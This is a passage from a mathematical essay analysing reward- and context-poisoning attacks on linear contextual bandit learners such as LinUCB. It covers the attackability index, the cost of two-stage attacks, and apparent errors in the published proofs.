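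$$\frac{R_T}{\epsilon^*},$$

which for LinUCB is about $d\sqrt{T}/\epsilon^*$ up to logarithms. The argument uses nothing about the learner except its regret guarantee.

A small index makes the attack slow. If the third arm in the example is $(-0.9,0)$ instead of $(-1,2)$, the index is about 0.053 and the best false vector is about $(-1.053,\,1)$. A learner with a regret bound of 2,000 over a million rounds could then choose rivals up to 38,000 times. With an index of 1, the limit would be 2,000.

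In that variant, the attacker can promote the target only by making one of its rivals look better than it is, which the attacks on separate parameters never required. The second arm's expected reward falls from 3 to 0.947, but the third arm's rises from −0.9 to 0.947. This happens because a single parameter vector has to fit all the false rewards, and any vector that lowers the second arm's reward far enough also raises the third's.

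Wang and colleagues assume their oracle attacker knows all of $\theta^*$, which is more than it needs. The false rewards depend on $\theta^*$ only through $\mu$, so an attacker who knows the feature vectors and the target's expected reward can run the same attack. This is why an attack is possible without the true parameters.

### A negative index protects LinUCB

An environment is not attackable if even one no-regret learner resists every attack of cost $o(T)$. Wang and colleagues use LinUCB as that learner in their proof.

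Suppose $\epsilon^*<0$ and an attacker with total cost $C_T=o(T)$ gets LinUCB to choose the target in some fixed fraction of the rounds. Take a late round in which LinUCB chooses the target after $n$ earlier choices of it, where $n$ is proportional to $T$. Since LinUCB picks the arm with the highest score, every rival $a$ satisfies

$$x_\dagger^\top\hat\theta_t + \beta_t\|x_\dagger\|_{V_t^{-1}} \;\ge\; x_a^\top\hat\theta_t + \beta_t\|x_a\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

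The target's bonus is at most $\beta_t/\sqrt n$. Since $\beta_t$ grows only like $\sqrt{\log t}$, this bonus shrinks to zero. The estimate of the target's reward also closes in on the truth, because its error is of order

$$\frac{C_T}{n} + \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt n},$$

where the first term comes from the tampering and the second from ordinary noise. The left side of the inequality therefore tends to $\mu$. The rival's bonus is never negative, so $x_a^\top\hat\theta_t$ can exceed $\mu$ by at most a vanishing amount, for every rival at once.

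The attacked estimate $\hat\theta_t$ is thus nearly a solution to the optimisation problem. Replacing its part along the target with the true $\theta_\parallel$ changes it very little and gives a vector whose margin is zero or only just below zero. But no vector has a margin larger than $\epsilon^*$, which is negative, so the attack can't exist. Under this argument, LinUCB chooses the target in only $o(T)$ rounds, so the attacker can't make it choose the target in even 1% of rounds in the long run. This result is stronger than the theorem requires.

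The estimate also has to meet the length limit, and Wang and colleagues ensure this by choosing the ridge constant $\lambda$. The value that works depends on the data, so the resistant learner is in effect LinUCB with its estimate confined to the unit ball. The proof doesn't need this step when the index is negative even without the length limit, as in the three-arm example.

The case where the index is exactly zero is harder to settle. Wang and colleagues classify it as unattackable. They argue that rivals are chosen rarely and so keep a larger bonus than the target, which would turn the near-tie into a strict inequality. But the error term $C_T/n$ can shrink more slowly than the rivals' bonuses, and then the inequality doesn't prove that the case is unattackable.

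The theorem fails in some of these cases. If the three original arms stay the same but the true parameter vector becomes $(1,0)$, the target is worth 0, its rivals are worth 1 and −1, and the index is zero. The attacker can present the false vector $(0,-\delta)$, under which the target appears to be worth $-\delta$ and both rivals $-2\delta$. This requires subtracting $\delta$ from the target's reward in nearly every round, for a total change of about $\delta T$, and falsifying the rivals' rewards at most $R_T/\delta$ times. LinUCB's regret is about $\sqrt T$, so with $\delta=T^{-1/4}$ both totals are about $T^{3/4}$, which is sublinear, and LinUCB chooses the target in nearly every round. This exception is narrow because it needs a target whose expected reward is exactly zero, but the theorem must exclude that case to hold.

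### Reading the index off the feature vectors

The index has a simple geometric interpretation that Wang and colleagues do not give. We can derive it from their problem by dropping the length limit and applying linear-programming duality.

Take any weighted average of the rivals' feature vectors that happens to be a multiple of the target's:

$$\sum_{a\ne\dagger} w_a x_a = c\,x_\dagger, \qquad w_a\ge 0,\quad \sum_{a\ne\dagger} w_a = 1 .$$

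Whatever false vector $\tilde\theta$ the attacker uses, the same weighted average of the rivals' apparent rewards is $c\,x_\dagger^\top\tilde\theta = c\mu$, because the target's reward stays fixed at $\mu$. At least one rival must then appear to be worth $c\mu$ or more, so the target's lead is at most $\mu(1-c)$. Every such average gives an upper bound of this kind, and by duality the attacker can reach the lowest of them:

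$$\epsilon^* = \min_{c}\; \mu(1-c),$$

where $c$ runs over all the values that weighted averages of the rivals can produce. If no average of the rivals is a multiple of the target, the attacker can make the lead as large as desired.

In the three-arm example, the halfway point between $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$ is $(0,2)$, which is twice the target. So $c=2$ and the index is $1\times(1-2)=-1$. Moving the third arm changes the answer:

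| Third arm | $c$ | Index | Values of $\alpha$ that make the target look best |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1,2)$ | 2 | −1 | none |
| $(-1,0)$ | 1 | 0 | none |
| $(-0.9,0)$ | 0.947 | 0.053 | between −1.11 and −1 |
| absent | none | no upper limit | anything below −1 |

The third row is an instance of an example that Wang and colleagues use to show how narrow the range of successful attacks can be. The attack exists, but an attacker who does not know $\mu$ is unlikely to hit that range on the first try.

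An example in their appendix is inconsistent with the formula. To study a hard but attackable case, they list the arms $(0,1)$, $(0.11,1.1)$ and $(-2,0)$ with true parameter vector $(0,0.5)$ and the first arm as target, and they report an index of 0.005. But a weighted average of the other two arms equals about 1.043 times the target, so the index is $0.5\times(1-1.043)\approx-0.021$ and the environment isn't attackable. The third arm is probably a misprint for $(-1,0)$, which gives an index of 0.0045 and matches their figure after rounding.

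### Which arms does the geometry protect?

Orthonormal arms have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so no average of the rivals is a multiple of the target. This is the ordinary bandit without features, and Wang and colleagues derive the known attacks on it as a corollary of their theorem. The corollary, that every target is attackable, is right if the parameter vector's length is not limited or if the target's reward is positive. Otherwise it can fail, because the proof lowers the rivals' false rewards without limit, which the length limit forbids. For example, with two orthonormal arms and a target worth −0.8, a false parameter vector of length at most 1 can't push the rival's reward below −0.6, so the index is −0.2.

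When the arms are distinct vectors of equal length, any target with a positive expected reward is attackable. The attacker can use $v=0$ as the certificate. The false parameter vector then points along the target, so the target has a larger inner product with it than any other arm does. Many systems scale all feature vectors to length 1, which makes every arm with a positive expected reward a possible target.

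Wang and colleagues simulated 30 random arms with 10 features each, all scaled to length 1, and redrew the environment until it was attackable. Every environment with a positive target reward is attackable. An environment with a negative target reward is attackable only if the line through the target misses all the averages of the other 29 arms. By Wendel's theorem, a classical result about random points, the chance of that is about 2%. Redrawing therefore mostly selected targets with positive rewards, and the simulations did not test whether attacks fail in unattackable environments.

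Many models include a constant feature, equal to 1 for every arm, to represent the baseline click rate. Any weighted average of the rivals then also has a 1 in that position, so $c$ can only be 1, and the target is attackable exactly when it lies outside the convex hull of the other arms. The same is true when the features of every arm sum to 1, even if nobody added a constant. This is the case for the politics, sport and mixed articles from the earlier example, whose features are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$. The mixed article lies halfway between the other two, so an attacker can promote either of them but not the mixed one. In the separate-parameter model, a convex hull of parameter vectors, rather than feature vectors, is used to work out which users an attacker can steer.

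With a constant feature, LinUCB never chooses an arm that lies inside the hull of the others, whatever rewards it receives. Its score for an arm is a linear estimate plus a norm, which is a convex function of the feature vector, so the score at a weighted average of several points can't exceed the highest score among those points. Accordingly, the mixed article came last in every column of the earlier table. LinUCB loses nothing by this when there is no attack, because under a linear model such an arm is never strictly the best.

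If there are no more arms than features and the feature vectors are linearly independent, an attacker can promote every arm, because no combination of the rivals is a multiple of the target. Protection generally requires many arms described by few features. Even then, if one feature is constant, an attacker can promote the arms at the corners of the convex hull. On a site with thousands of articles and six features, an attacker could probably promote all of the most distinctive articles but not most of the middling ones.

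### How much safety does "unattackable" promise?

The theorem guarantees that LinUCB resists the attack, but other no-regret learners may not. If a site with the three original arms ignores the features and runs context-free UCB, an attacker can lower the second and third arms' rewards independently and promote the target with the logarithmic-cost attack of Jun and colleagues. LinUCB resists because it fits all the rewards with one parameter vector, and no such vector makes the target the best arm.

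An attacker with a linear budget can still defeat LinUCB in this example, by a strange route. Raising the target's reward doesn't help: if the target appears to be worth $s>0$, one of its rivals appears to be worth at least $2s$. The attacker has to lower the target's reward below zero. Under the false vector $(0,-1)$ the target looks worth −1 and both rivals −2, so LinUCB settles on the target, at a cost of about 2 in every round. Whether such a route exists depends on where the averages of the rivals meet the line through the target:

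| Possible values of $c$ | Target's true reward is positive | Target's true reward is negative |
|---|---|---|
| none | attackable | attackable |
| all below 1 | attackable | a linear cost is needed |
| 1 is among them | LinUCB resists at any cost, barring ties | LinUCB resists at any cost, barring ties |
| all above 1 | a linear cost is needed | attackable |

The table ignores the length limit. The possible values of $c$ form an interval, so the four rows cover every case. The sign of the reward matters because, in a linear model without a constant feature, doubling a vector doubles its predicted reward. An arm whose vector is twice the target's therefore has a better predicted reward than the target when rewards are positive and a worse one when they are negative.

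A total shift that grows linearly with the number of rounds may still be small enough to be practical for an attacker. A target with a value of 0.02 in the last row needs a shift of little more than 0.02 per round, or about 20,000 over a million rounds.

### Beyond a fixed set of arms

On a real site, the available articles and their features change from visit to visit. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the characterisation to linear Markov decision processes, which include changing arm sets as a simple case. In a Markov decision process, the learner passes through a sequence of states, and its action in each state affects both the immediate reward and the next state. In a linear one, the expected reward and the probability of each next state are linear in a feature vector for the current state and action. The attacker's target is now a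 policy, which specifies an action for each state.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use an optimisation problem of the same form as that of Wang and colleagues. The attacker looks for false reward parameters that leave the rewards along the target policy's path unchanged. In every state on that path, the target action's Q-value, the total reward the learner expects from taking an action and following the policy afterwards, must also exceed every other action's by at least $\epsilon$. The policy is attackable if and only if the best $\epsilon$ is positive. The resistant learner in the proof is LSVI-UCB, which extends LinUCB's ridge regression and bonus to sequences of states. The paper treats a best $\epsilon$ of zero separately and classes it as unattackable for attackers who leave the target's rewards unchanged, a restriction that excludes the small per-round changes in the counterexample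 above.

When each episode has a single step, the condition reduces to that of Wang and colleagues. If there are also several possible starting states, the problem is a contextual bandit in which each kind of visitor brings a different set of feature vectors. One false parameter vector must then preserve the target's reward for every kind of visitor and make that reward the highest for all of them, which is harder than doing so for one.

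The separate-parameter model fits into this scheme, and the noise rule, which gives every rival a parameter vector of zeros, is one solution. If the context includes a constant feature and the attacker knows the target's rewards, those rewards don't need to be positive, because the attacker can set the rivals' false rewards to any constant below the target's minimum. But if some visitors have context $x$ and others $-x$, the target's lead over a rival for the first group becomes an equal deficit for the second, so no false parameters can make the target better for both. Wang and colleagues describe the separate-parameter model as always attackable, which is true only under conditions such as positive target rewards or a constant feature.

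With longer sequences of actions, protection is possible even when the feature vectors do not overlap. An action may attract the learner because of the state it leads to, and if that state lies on the target policy's path, the attacker has to leave the state's rewards unchanged. The attacker can still reduce the action's immediate reward, but a limit on false rewards may prevent a large enough reduction. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that a known two-step counterexample has an index of −0.1 for this kind of problem.

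They also attacked both vulnerable and robust environments, an experiment that is missing for linear bandits. They learned approximate linear representations of three simulated control tasks and sorted the resulting environments by index until they had 100 of each kind. The targets were perverse versions of the original goals, such as making a running robot run backwards. Over 20,000 episodes, the attacked learner converged to the target policy in 97 to 100% of the environments that the index marked as vulnerable. The attack failed in 88 to 93% of those marked as robust.

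The result supports the index as a predictor, with reservations. One attack's failure doesn't show that every attack would fail, and around one in ten "robust" environments were successfully attacked. The convergence measure compares the weights of two neural networks, but networks can behave alike with quite different weights. The predictions also concern the learned representations, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues warn that they may not hold for the original tasks, although they claim in their conclusion that the predictions are accurate for those too.

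*Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) contains a similar theorem for a learner that chooses a set of basic arms in each round and sees an outcome for each, such as a site that recommends several items at once. The attacker sets the outcomes of all basic arms outside the target set to the worst possible value. The attack works if the target set then beats every other set, but a standard learner resists it if some other set still wins. Every target can be attacked when the learner is ranking search results, but some targets can't be when it is choosing a route. For example, suppose the target route has ten roads with a delay of 0.5 each, and a single road connects the same two places. The attacker can raise the single road's apparent delay only to the maximum of 1, which is still less than the target's total of 5. The theorem doesn't cover exact ties, because the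 outcome would depend on how the learner breaks them.

Less is known about rewards that are not linear in the features. In a generalised linear model, the expected reward is an increasing function of $x_a^\top\theta$, such as a logistic curve for clicks. An increasing function doesn't change which arm is best, and it preserves the target's reward whenever $x_\dagger^\top\theta$ stays the same. So if the index is positive, the attacker still has a consistent false problem, and the oracle attack works against any no-regret learner for that model. The other half of the result, that some arms cannot be promoted, would need a new proof for the corresponding learner. For rewards that are merely smooth in the features, *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) gives conditions under which attacks succeed against two kinds of learner on a budget far smaller than the number of rounds,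 but not a complete characterisation.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) suggests the most general form of this idea, though it involves no attacker. It studies a learner that knows a finite list of possible reward functions, linear or not, and always picks the arm that looks best, without exploring. A decoy is a reward function on the list that gives one inferior arm its true expected reward and makes that arm the best. If a decoy exists, then after one initial sample per arm the greedy learner has a positive chance of choosing the inferior arm forever. If none exists, its regret grows only logarithmically.

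The oracle attack presents the learner with a decoy, a false problem in which the target keeps its true reward and is the best arm. Slivkins and colleagues do not discuss attacks, but the sufficiency proof also applies to attacks, so an attacker needs little corruption to promote any arm that has a decoy. The arms an attacker can promote are the same ones on which a greedy learner can get stuck through bad luck. Slivkins and colleagues also found that the greedy learner fails on almost all linear bandit problems without contexts, so almost all of those problems contain at least one inferior arm that an attacker could promote, even if the geometry rules out promoting others.

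## What does a reward attack cost when the attacker does not know the true parameters?

The oracle attack requires only the feature vectors and the target's true expected reward $\mu$. An attacker who doesn't know $\mu$ can learn it only from the target's rewards, but a learner that estimates that the target is inferior soon stops choosing it. Wang and colleagues address this with a two-stage attack. The attacker first makes the learner choose the target often enough for the attacker to estimate $\mu$, then switches to an attack close to the oracle attack.

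### An imitation stage and an attack stage

Before the first round, the attacker looks for the parameter vector $\theta_0$, of length at most 1, under which the target beats every rival by the widest margin. This vector may change the target's reward. If the best margin isn't positive, which happens exactly when the target lies in the convex hull of its rivals, the attacker gives up. This check misses some unattackable cases. The unattackable three-arm example passes because the target beats both rivals under $(0,-1)$, the false vector that a linear-cost attacker would use there.

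In the imitation stage, which lasts for the first $T_1$ rounds, the attacker replaces every reward, including the target's, with the reward that $\theta_0$ predicts plus noise. To the learner, this looks like an unattacked problem in which the target is best, so a learner like LinUCB chooses the target in all but about $\sqrt{T_1}$ of these rounds. The attacker averages the target's true rewards to get an estimate $\hat\mu$, whose error is about $1/\sqrt{T_1}$ times the noise level.

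The attacker then computes the attackability index with $\hat\mu$ in place of $\mu$. If the index is positive, the solution gives a false vector $\tilde\theta$ for the attack stage, which lasts for the remaining rounds. The attacker now uses $\tilde\theta$ to falsify only the rivals' rewards.

One thing still needs repair. The learner's data contain $n$ false rewards for the target, where $n$ is nearly $T_1$, and these fit $\theta_0$ instead of $\tilde\theta$. Ridge regression uses only the sum of features times rewards, so the attacker can correct the whole batch at once. When the learner first chooses the target in the attack stage, the attacker reports

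$$n\,x_\dagger^\top(\tilde\theta-\theta_0) + x_\dagger^\top\tilde\theta + \text{noise}.$$

For example, suppose the arms are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the first is the target, and $\mu = 0.2$. The best vector for the imitation stage is about $(0.71,-0.71)$, so the target appears to have an expected reward of about 0.71. If the learner chooses the target 90 times and the attacker's estimate is exact, the correcting reward is $90\times(0.2-0.71)+0.2$, or about −45. LinUCB would accept this reward, but a site that counts clicks would never record a negative value.

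### How long should the imitation stage be?

A longer imitation stage gives a better estimate of $\mu$, but the attacker pays a roughly constant amount in each of its rounds and leaves more false data about the rivals behind. Wang and colleagues weigh these effects with a lemma about ridge regression. Let $S'$ be the total corruption of the rivals' rewards, measured against what $\tilde\theta$ predicts, and let $\gamma$ bound the error in each of the target's rewards. With high probability,

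$$\|\tilde\theta-\hat\theta_t\|_{V_t} \;\le\; \beta_t + \frac{S'}{\sqrt\lambda} + \gamma\sqrt t .$$

The imitation stage contributes about $\sqrt{T_1}$ to $S'$, because that is roughly how often the learner chose a rival. The target's true rewards in the attack stage differ from what $\tilde\theta$ predicts by the error in $\hat\mu$, so $\gamma$ is about $1/\sqrt{T_1}$. Wang and colleagues multiply the right-hand side by about $\sqrt{dT}$ to bound the learner's regret in the false problem, and divide by $\epsilon^*$ to bound the number of rounds spent on rivals. Without the logarithms and the factor for $d$, the result is

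$$N(T) \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{\epsilon^*}\left(\sqrt{T_1}+\sqrt{\frac{T}{T_1}}\right)\sqrt T \;=\; \frac{1}{\epsilon^*}\left(\sqrt{T\,T_1}+\frac{T}{\sqrt{T_1}}\right).$$

The total cost is of the same order plus $T_1$. The first term rises with $T_1$ and the second falls, and they are equal at $T_1=\sqrt T$, where both are $T^{3/4}$. Over a million rounds with an index of 1, the two terms add up to about 63,000 if the imitation stage has 1,000 rounds, and to 110,000 if it has 100 or 10,000.

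Robust Phase Elimination, the learner from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, drops arms in batches and allows for corrupted rewards. Its regret bound includes a term that grows with the square of the total corruption. The imitation stage corrupts about $T_1$ rewards, which adds $T_1^2$, and an error of $\gamma$ in the target's rewards in every round adds about $\gamma T = T/\sqrt{T_1}$. Setting these equal gives $T_1=T^{2/5}$ and a cost of about $T^{4/5}$. The attacker can skip the correcting reward because the learner already allows for corruption.

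| Learner | Rounds | Imitation stage | Order of cost, index 1 | Order of cost, index 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| LinUCB | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 316,000 |
| Robust Phase Elimination | 10,000 | 40 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Robust Phase Elimination | 1,000,000 | 251 | 63,000 | 631,000 |

Dividing the index by ten multiplies the bound by ten. At 10,000 rounds and an index of 0.1, both bounds on the number of falsified rounds are at least the number of rounds played, so neither is informative. The table also omits the factor $d$ for LinUCB. With ten features, the LinUCB bound is informative over a million rounds only if the index is above about 0.3, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

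### Two problems with the result for Robust Phase Elimination

The formula printed in the corollary for this learner doesn't give the stated rate. Its middle term is $\sqrt{dT}/\sqrt{T_1}$ times logarithms, where the derivation above has $T/\sqrt{T_1}$. Over a million rounds with $T_1=251$, and leaving out $d$, the printed term is 63 and the derived one is 63,000. If the printed version were right, the attacker could shorten the imitation stage to $T^{1/4}$ rounds or fewer and keep the attack cost to about $\sqrt T$. But Wang and colleagues describe the term in their text as growing like $\gamma T$, which is the reasonable reading because an error of $\gamma$ in a round can add about $\gamma$ to the attack cost. The root sign should probably cover only $d$, which makes the term $\sqrt d\,T/\sqrt{T_1}$ and gives the stated $T^{4/5}$.

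The second problem is that the imitation stage may end before the learner uses any of the false rewards. Robust Phase Elimination works in epochs and doesn't react to any reward until an epoch ends. With ten features, the published version's first epoch lasts at least 750 rounds. An imitation stage of 40 or 251 rounds would end before then, so the false rewards couldn't make the learner favour the target during it. The stage's length, $T^{2/5}$, exceeds 750 only when $T$ is above about 15 million. The argument that the attacker collects nearly $T_1$ true rewards for the target therefore doesn't hold for the published algorithm at ordinary horizons, though an implementation with shorter epochs would avoid the problem.

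### Does LinUCB tolerate corruption below $\sqrt T$?

Wang and colleagues also use the lemma to argue that LinUCB is fairly robust. They state that its regret stays sublinear whenever the total corruption $S$ is $o(\sqrt T)$. The regret bound they have in mind is about $S\sqrt T$. This is hard to reconcile with the attack of Jun and colleagues, which defeats context-free UCB with total corruption logarithmic in $T$.

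A two-arm example shows that the claim fails for ordinary LinUCB. Let the arms be $(0.5,0)$ and $(0,0.75)$ and the true parameter vector $(0.5,0.5)$, so the arms are worth 0.25 and 0.375. Whenever the learner chooses the second arm, the attacker subtracts 0.25 from the reward. The learner then sees the same rewards as in an uncorrupted problem with parameter vector $(0.5, 0.167)$, where the second arm is worth 0.125 and the first is best. In that problem, LinUCB chooses the second arm only about $(\log T)^2$ times, by the same sum of squared bonuses that bounded its mistakes under the noise rule. The attacker changes the reward by 0.25 in each of those rounds and the learner loses 0.125 in each remaining round, so total corruption far below $\sqrt T$ causes linear regret.

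The example adapts a lower bound in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* that covers every learner. If a learner guarantees regret of at most $R$ without an attack, an attacker with a budget of $2R$ can force linear regret on some two-arm problem. (The printed proof gives the second arm different feature vectors in the honest and attacked problems, which the learner could notice. Changing the parameter vector instead, as here, repairs it.)

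The lemma is sound because it only bounds the error of an estimate. The problem is in the regret calculation in Wang and colleagues' Appendix C, which assumes that the target's score is never below its value under $\tilde\theta$. This is guaranteed only if the uncertainty bonus is large enough to cover the corruption as well as the noise. A few lines later, the calculation does use the lemma's full error bound, including the corruption, as the radius in the bonus. Ordinary LinUCB uses the radius $\beta_t$, which has no corruption term. The $S\sqrt T$ bound therefore applies to a modified LinUCB whose radius is larger by about $S/\sqrt\lambda$, and setting that radius requires knowing an upper bound on $S$ in advance.

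The modified learner resists the attack in the two-arm example. Its bonus for an arm it has tried $N$ times is about $S/\sqrt N$, so it keeps returning to the second arm until $N$ is around $64S^2$. Sustaining the attack for that long would cost about $16S^2$, which is more than $S$.

An experiment in the same lower-bound paper is consistent with this. With 5 features, 50 arms and 40,000 rounds, the attacker had a budget of 150, below $\sqrt T = 200$. Average final regret was similar for all the learners. But in the two worst of ten runs, the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling was still growing linearly at the end, while that of Robust Phase Elimination had levelled off. Results from a single horizon can't settle a claim about growth rates, so the main evidence here is the two-arm argument.

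The proof of the $T^{3/4}$ cost uses the same calculation, and so as written it doesn't cover ordinary LinUCB. The attack probably works anyway, and a different count suggests that it could cost much less. Let $\theta'$ be the vector that combines the target's true reward with the attacker's certificate. The target's true rewards fit $\theta'$ exactly, so the error in $\hat\mu$ affects only the rivals' false rewards, and the learner sees few of those. Let $\epsilon'$ be the target's margin under $\theta'$, $n$ the number of times the learner has already chosen the target, and $D$ the amount that all remaining corruption adds to the estimation error. LinUCB can choose rival $a$ only if

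$$\epsilon' \;\le\; \frac{D}{\sqrt n} + (2\beta_t + D)\,\|x_a\|_{V_t^{-1}} .$$

The imitation stage has already made $n$ large. Once $D/\sqrt n$ is below $\epsilon'/2$, the learner chooses a rival only if that rival has a substantial bonus, and the squared bonuses sum to at most a multiple of $d\log T$. For a fixed positive index, the total cost is therefore at most a power of $\log T$ if the length of the imitation stage is a suitable power of $\log T$ and the attacker switches stages at a moment when the learner chooses the target.

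This is a sketch, and Wang and colleagues do not give it. It also replaces $1/\epsilon^*$ with at least $1/\epsilon^{*2}$, with large constants. With ten features and an index of 0.1, $d^2/\epsilon^{*2}$ is 10,000, and multiplying by $(\ln T)^2$ gives almost two million for a run of a million rounds. The published argument does not prove the rate against ordinary LinUCB. The sketch suggests a far lower rate for very long runs, but neither argument predicts the cost of an attack at the horizons people simulate.

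### What the simulations tested

Wang and colleagues ran the oracle attack and the two-stage attack against both LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination for 10,000 rounds, and averaged the results over ten runs. They used the random environments with 30 unit-length arms described earlier, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In all four combinations, the learner chose the target in most rounds. The two-stage attack had a higher cost than the oracle attack against the same learner. Attacks on Robust Phase Elimination had a higher cost than attacks on LinUCB, and made the learner choose the target less often. Against both learners, the cost of the two-stage attack rose almost linearly during the imitation stage and much more slowly afterwards.

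Wang and colleagues kept only attackable environments, so the attacker never had to recognise an unattackable one and stop. They also did not vary the index and used only one horizon, so their runs don't show how the cost changes with the index or whether the cost grows like $T^{3/4}$.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues counted how often the attacker wrongly declared an environment unattackable. They used the three-arm environment with the probable misprint, where the index should be 0.0045 and the target's reward is 0.5, and ran each setting 100 times. With noise of 0.1, about ten rounds of imitation were enough to avoid this error, and even with noise of 0.3 the errors almost disappeared after 50 rounds.

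This test is easy even though the index is tiny. When the length limit doesn't matter, the index is $\mu$ times a number that depends only on the feature vectors and the sign of $\mu$, so the attacker gets the verdict right as long as $\hat\mu$ has the correct sign. In this environment, with the third arm corrected to $(-1,0)$, the length limit means that an estimate above about 0.74 also gives the wrong verdict. An estimate of 0.6 gives the right verdict even though it is badly off. The verdict is hard to get right when the target's true reward is close to zero.

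Carrying out the attack requires a much more precise estimate $\hat\mu$ of the target's reward. The certificate makes both rivals appear to have a reward of about $0.991\,\hat\mu$, while the target keeps its true reward of 0.5, so the rivals look better than the target if $\hat\mu$ is above 0.5045. Even with 100 true rewards for the target and noise of 0.1, this happens about one time in three. To keep the estimate's error below 0.0045 in most runs, the attacker needs about 2,000 true rewards, so an imitation stage of $\sqrt T$ rounds is long enough only when $T$ reaches about four million. The experiment counted only false negatives, so it doesn't show how often an attack fails after a correct "attackable" verdict.

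### What the learner could notice

Even if the attacker avoids the single huge correction, the target's average reward changes abruptly when the imitation stage ends. In the two-arm example it drops from 0.71 to 0.2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a learner with a change detector could discover the attack, and they leave attacks on such learners to future work. A learner that clips rewards to the interval from 0 to 1 would also discard most of the correction. The attacker could instead spread the correction over many rounds, but if the target's average reward is 0.2 and the correction is −45, the attacker would have to erase every click on the target for about 230 visits.

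An attacker who doesn't know the true parameters can avoid a change between stages when the feature vectors are linearly independent. Any set of average rewards then fits some parameter vector, although that vector may be longer than the learner's model allows. If the attacker knows only that the target's average reward is above some number $m$, it can use a version of the noise rule with no imitation stage, reporting $m$ plus noise for every rival from the first round. When rewards are clicks and the target gets any, $m=0$ works. Wang and colleagues believe that an attacker without the true parameters can hardly avoid the change, because the range of false vectors that work may be very narrow, and it is narrow in environments like the one in the last experiment.

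### How cheap could an attack be?

Nobody has proved a lower bound on the cost for the shared-parameter model that would show whether $T^{3/4}$ is close to the best possible, and Wang and colleagues list this as an open problem. For context-free bandits the answer is known to within small factors. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) contains a lower bound of order $\Delta+\sigma\sqrt{\log T}$ for UCB with two arms, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their true rewards. The reasoning looks at the last time $t$ that UCB chooses the target, when it has tried the better arm $N$ times. For the target to have the higher score at that point, the attacker must have lowered the better arm's average by about $\Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t/N}$. Lowering an average of $N$ rewards takes $N$ times as much in total, so the cost is at least about

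$$N\Delta + 3\sigma\sqrt{N\ln t} \;\ge\; \Delta+3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t}.$$

With a gap of 0.7, noise of 0.1 and a million rounds, that is about 1.8, whereas the two-stage bound for the same number of rounds is more than 30,000.

The minimum attack cost depends heavily on what the attacker knows and is allowed to change. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves matching upper and lower bounds for attackers who don't know which algorithm they face, in a setting where true rewards can change arbitrarily and arms have no features. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) treats an attacker who poisons the log of past data from which context-free UCB starts. Rewards there have a floor, which can greatly increase the cost of an attack that would otherwise need very little corruption. When the target arm's rewards are close to the floor, lowering the other arms' rewards isn't enough. The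 attacker must also keep the target's average some distance $\rho$ above the floor, at a cost proportional to $T\rho$, while the cost of suppressing the other arms grows like $\log T/\rho^2$. The best choice of $\rho$ gives a total cost of about $T^{2/3}(\log T)^{1/3}$, again with a matching lower bound.

The closest successor to the two-stage attack, by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, applies to linear Markov decision processes. The attacker spreads the correction over later rounds and keeps all rewards between 0 and 1. This does not lower the attack cost, which again contains $\sqrt{T\,T_1}+T/\sqrt{T_1}$ and is about $T^{3/4}$ at its lowest. Their theorem also assumes, without proving, that the imitation stage succeeds, that a suitable schedule of corrections exists, and that the learner's regret guarantee still holds after the switch between stages. They note that a failed test shows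 only that this particular attack is not certified to work, and that another attack might still succeed.

Wang and colleagues suggest a way to lower the cost that also removes the need to know $T$ in advance. The attacker plans for a short run. If the run continues, the attacker treats all the rounds so far as the imitation stage of a longer run, whose length is the square of the previous one. An attacker who starts with a run of 10 rounds would re-estimate $\mu$ after 10, 100 and 10,000 rounds, using more true rewards each time. They sketch this attack but don't analyse its cost. They also leave open whether a single attack could work on every no-regret learner when $\mu$ is unknown, since the best length for the imitation stage depends on the learner.

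## How can false contexts steer LinUCB when the rewards are true?

An attacker can also promote an article by giving LinUCB false descriptions of visitors, without changing any click reports. Garcelon and colleagues' method, ConicAttack, works in the separate-parameter model and changes only the length of a context, not its direction. When LinUCB is about to choose an arm outside the target set, the attacker multiplies the context $x_t$ by a factor $\alpha$ greater than 1, so LinUCB receives $\alpha x_t$.

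The visitor's response doesn't change, so the reward still averages $x_t^\top\theta_a$. But LinUCB records it with a context scaled to $\alpha$ times its true length. A linear model predicts four times the reward for a context four times as long, so an ordinary reward counts as evidence that the arm is poor.

To choose $\alpha$, the attacker needs a number $\nu>0$ such that every visitor has at least one target arm worth $\nu$ or more. ConicAttack then sets $\alpha = 2/\nu$. If $\nu=0.5$, then $\alpha=4$, so a rival worth 0.9 looks worth about 0.225, while the best target still looks worth at least 0.5. The 2 is a safety margin. Since no rival is worth more than 1, the best target still looks better than every rival as long as the attacker's estimate of $\nu$ is less than twice the true value.

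Garcelon and colleagues suggest that an advertiser could estimate $\nu$ from its earlier campaigns for the same product. A larger target set also helps the attacker because it can raise $\nu$. Suppose a sports article is worth 0.6 to sports fans and 0.05 to readers of politics, and a politics article is worth the reverse. If the attacker accepts either article as a target instead of promoting only one, $\nu$ rises from 0.05 to 0.6, and the factor by which the attacker must stretch contexts falls from 40 to 3.3.

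### Why the estimate shrinks

Suppose the attacker has stretched the context in every round in which LinUCB chose rival $a$. With sums over those rounds, LinUCB's ridge estimate for that arm is

$$\tilde\theta_a = \Big(\lambda I + \alpha^2\sum_s x_s x_s^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_s \alpha x_s r_s = \frac1\alpha\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\alpha^2} I + \sum_s x_s x_s^\top\Big)^{-1}\sum_s x_s r_s .$$

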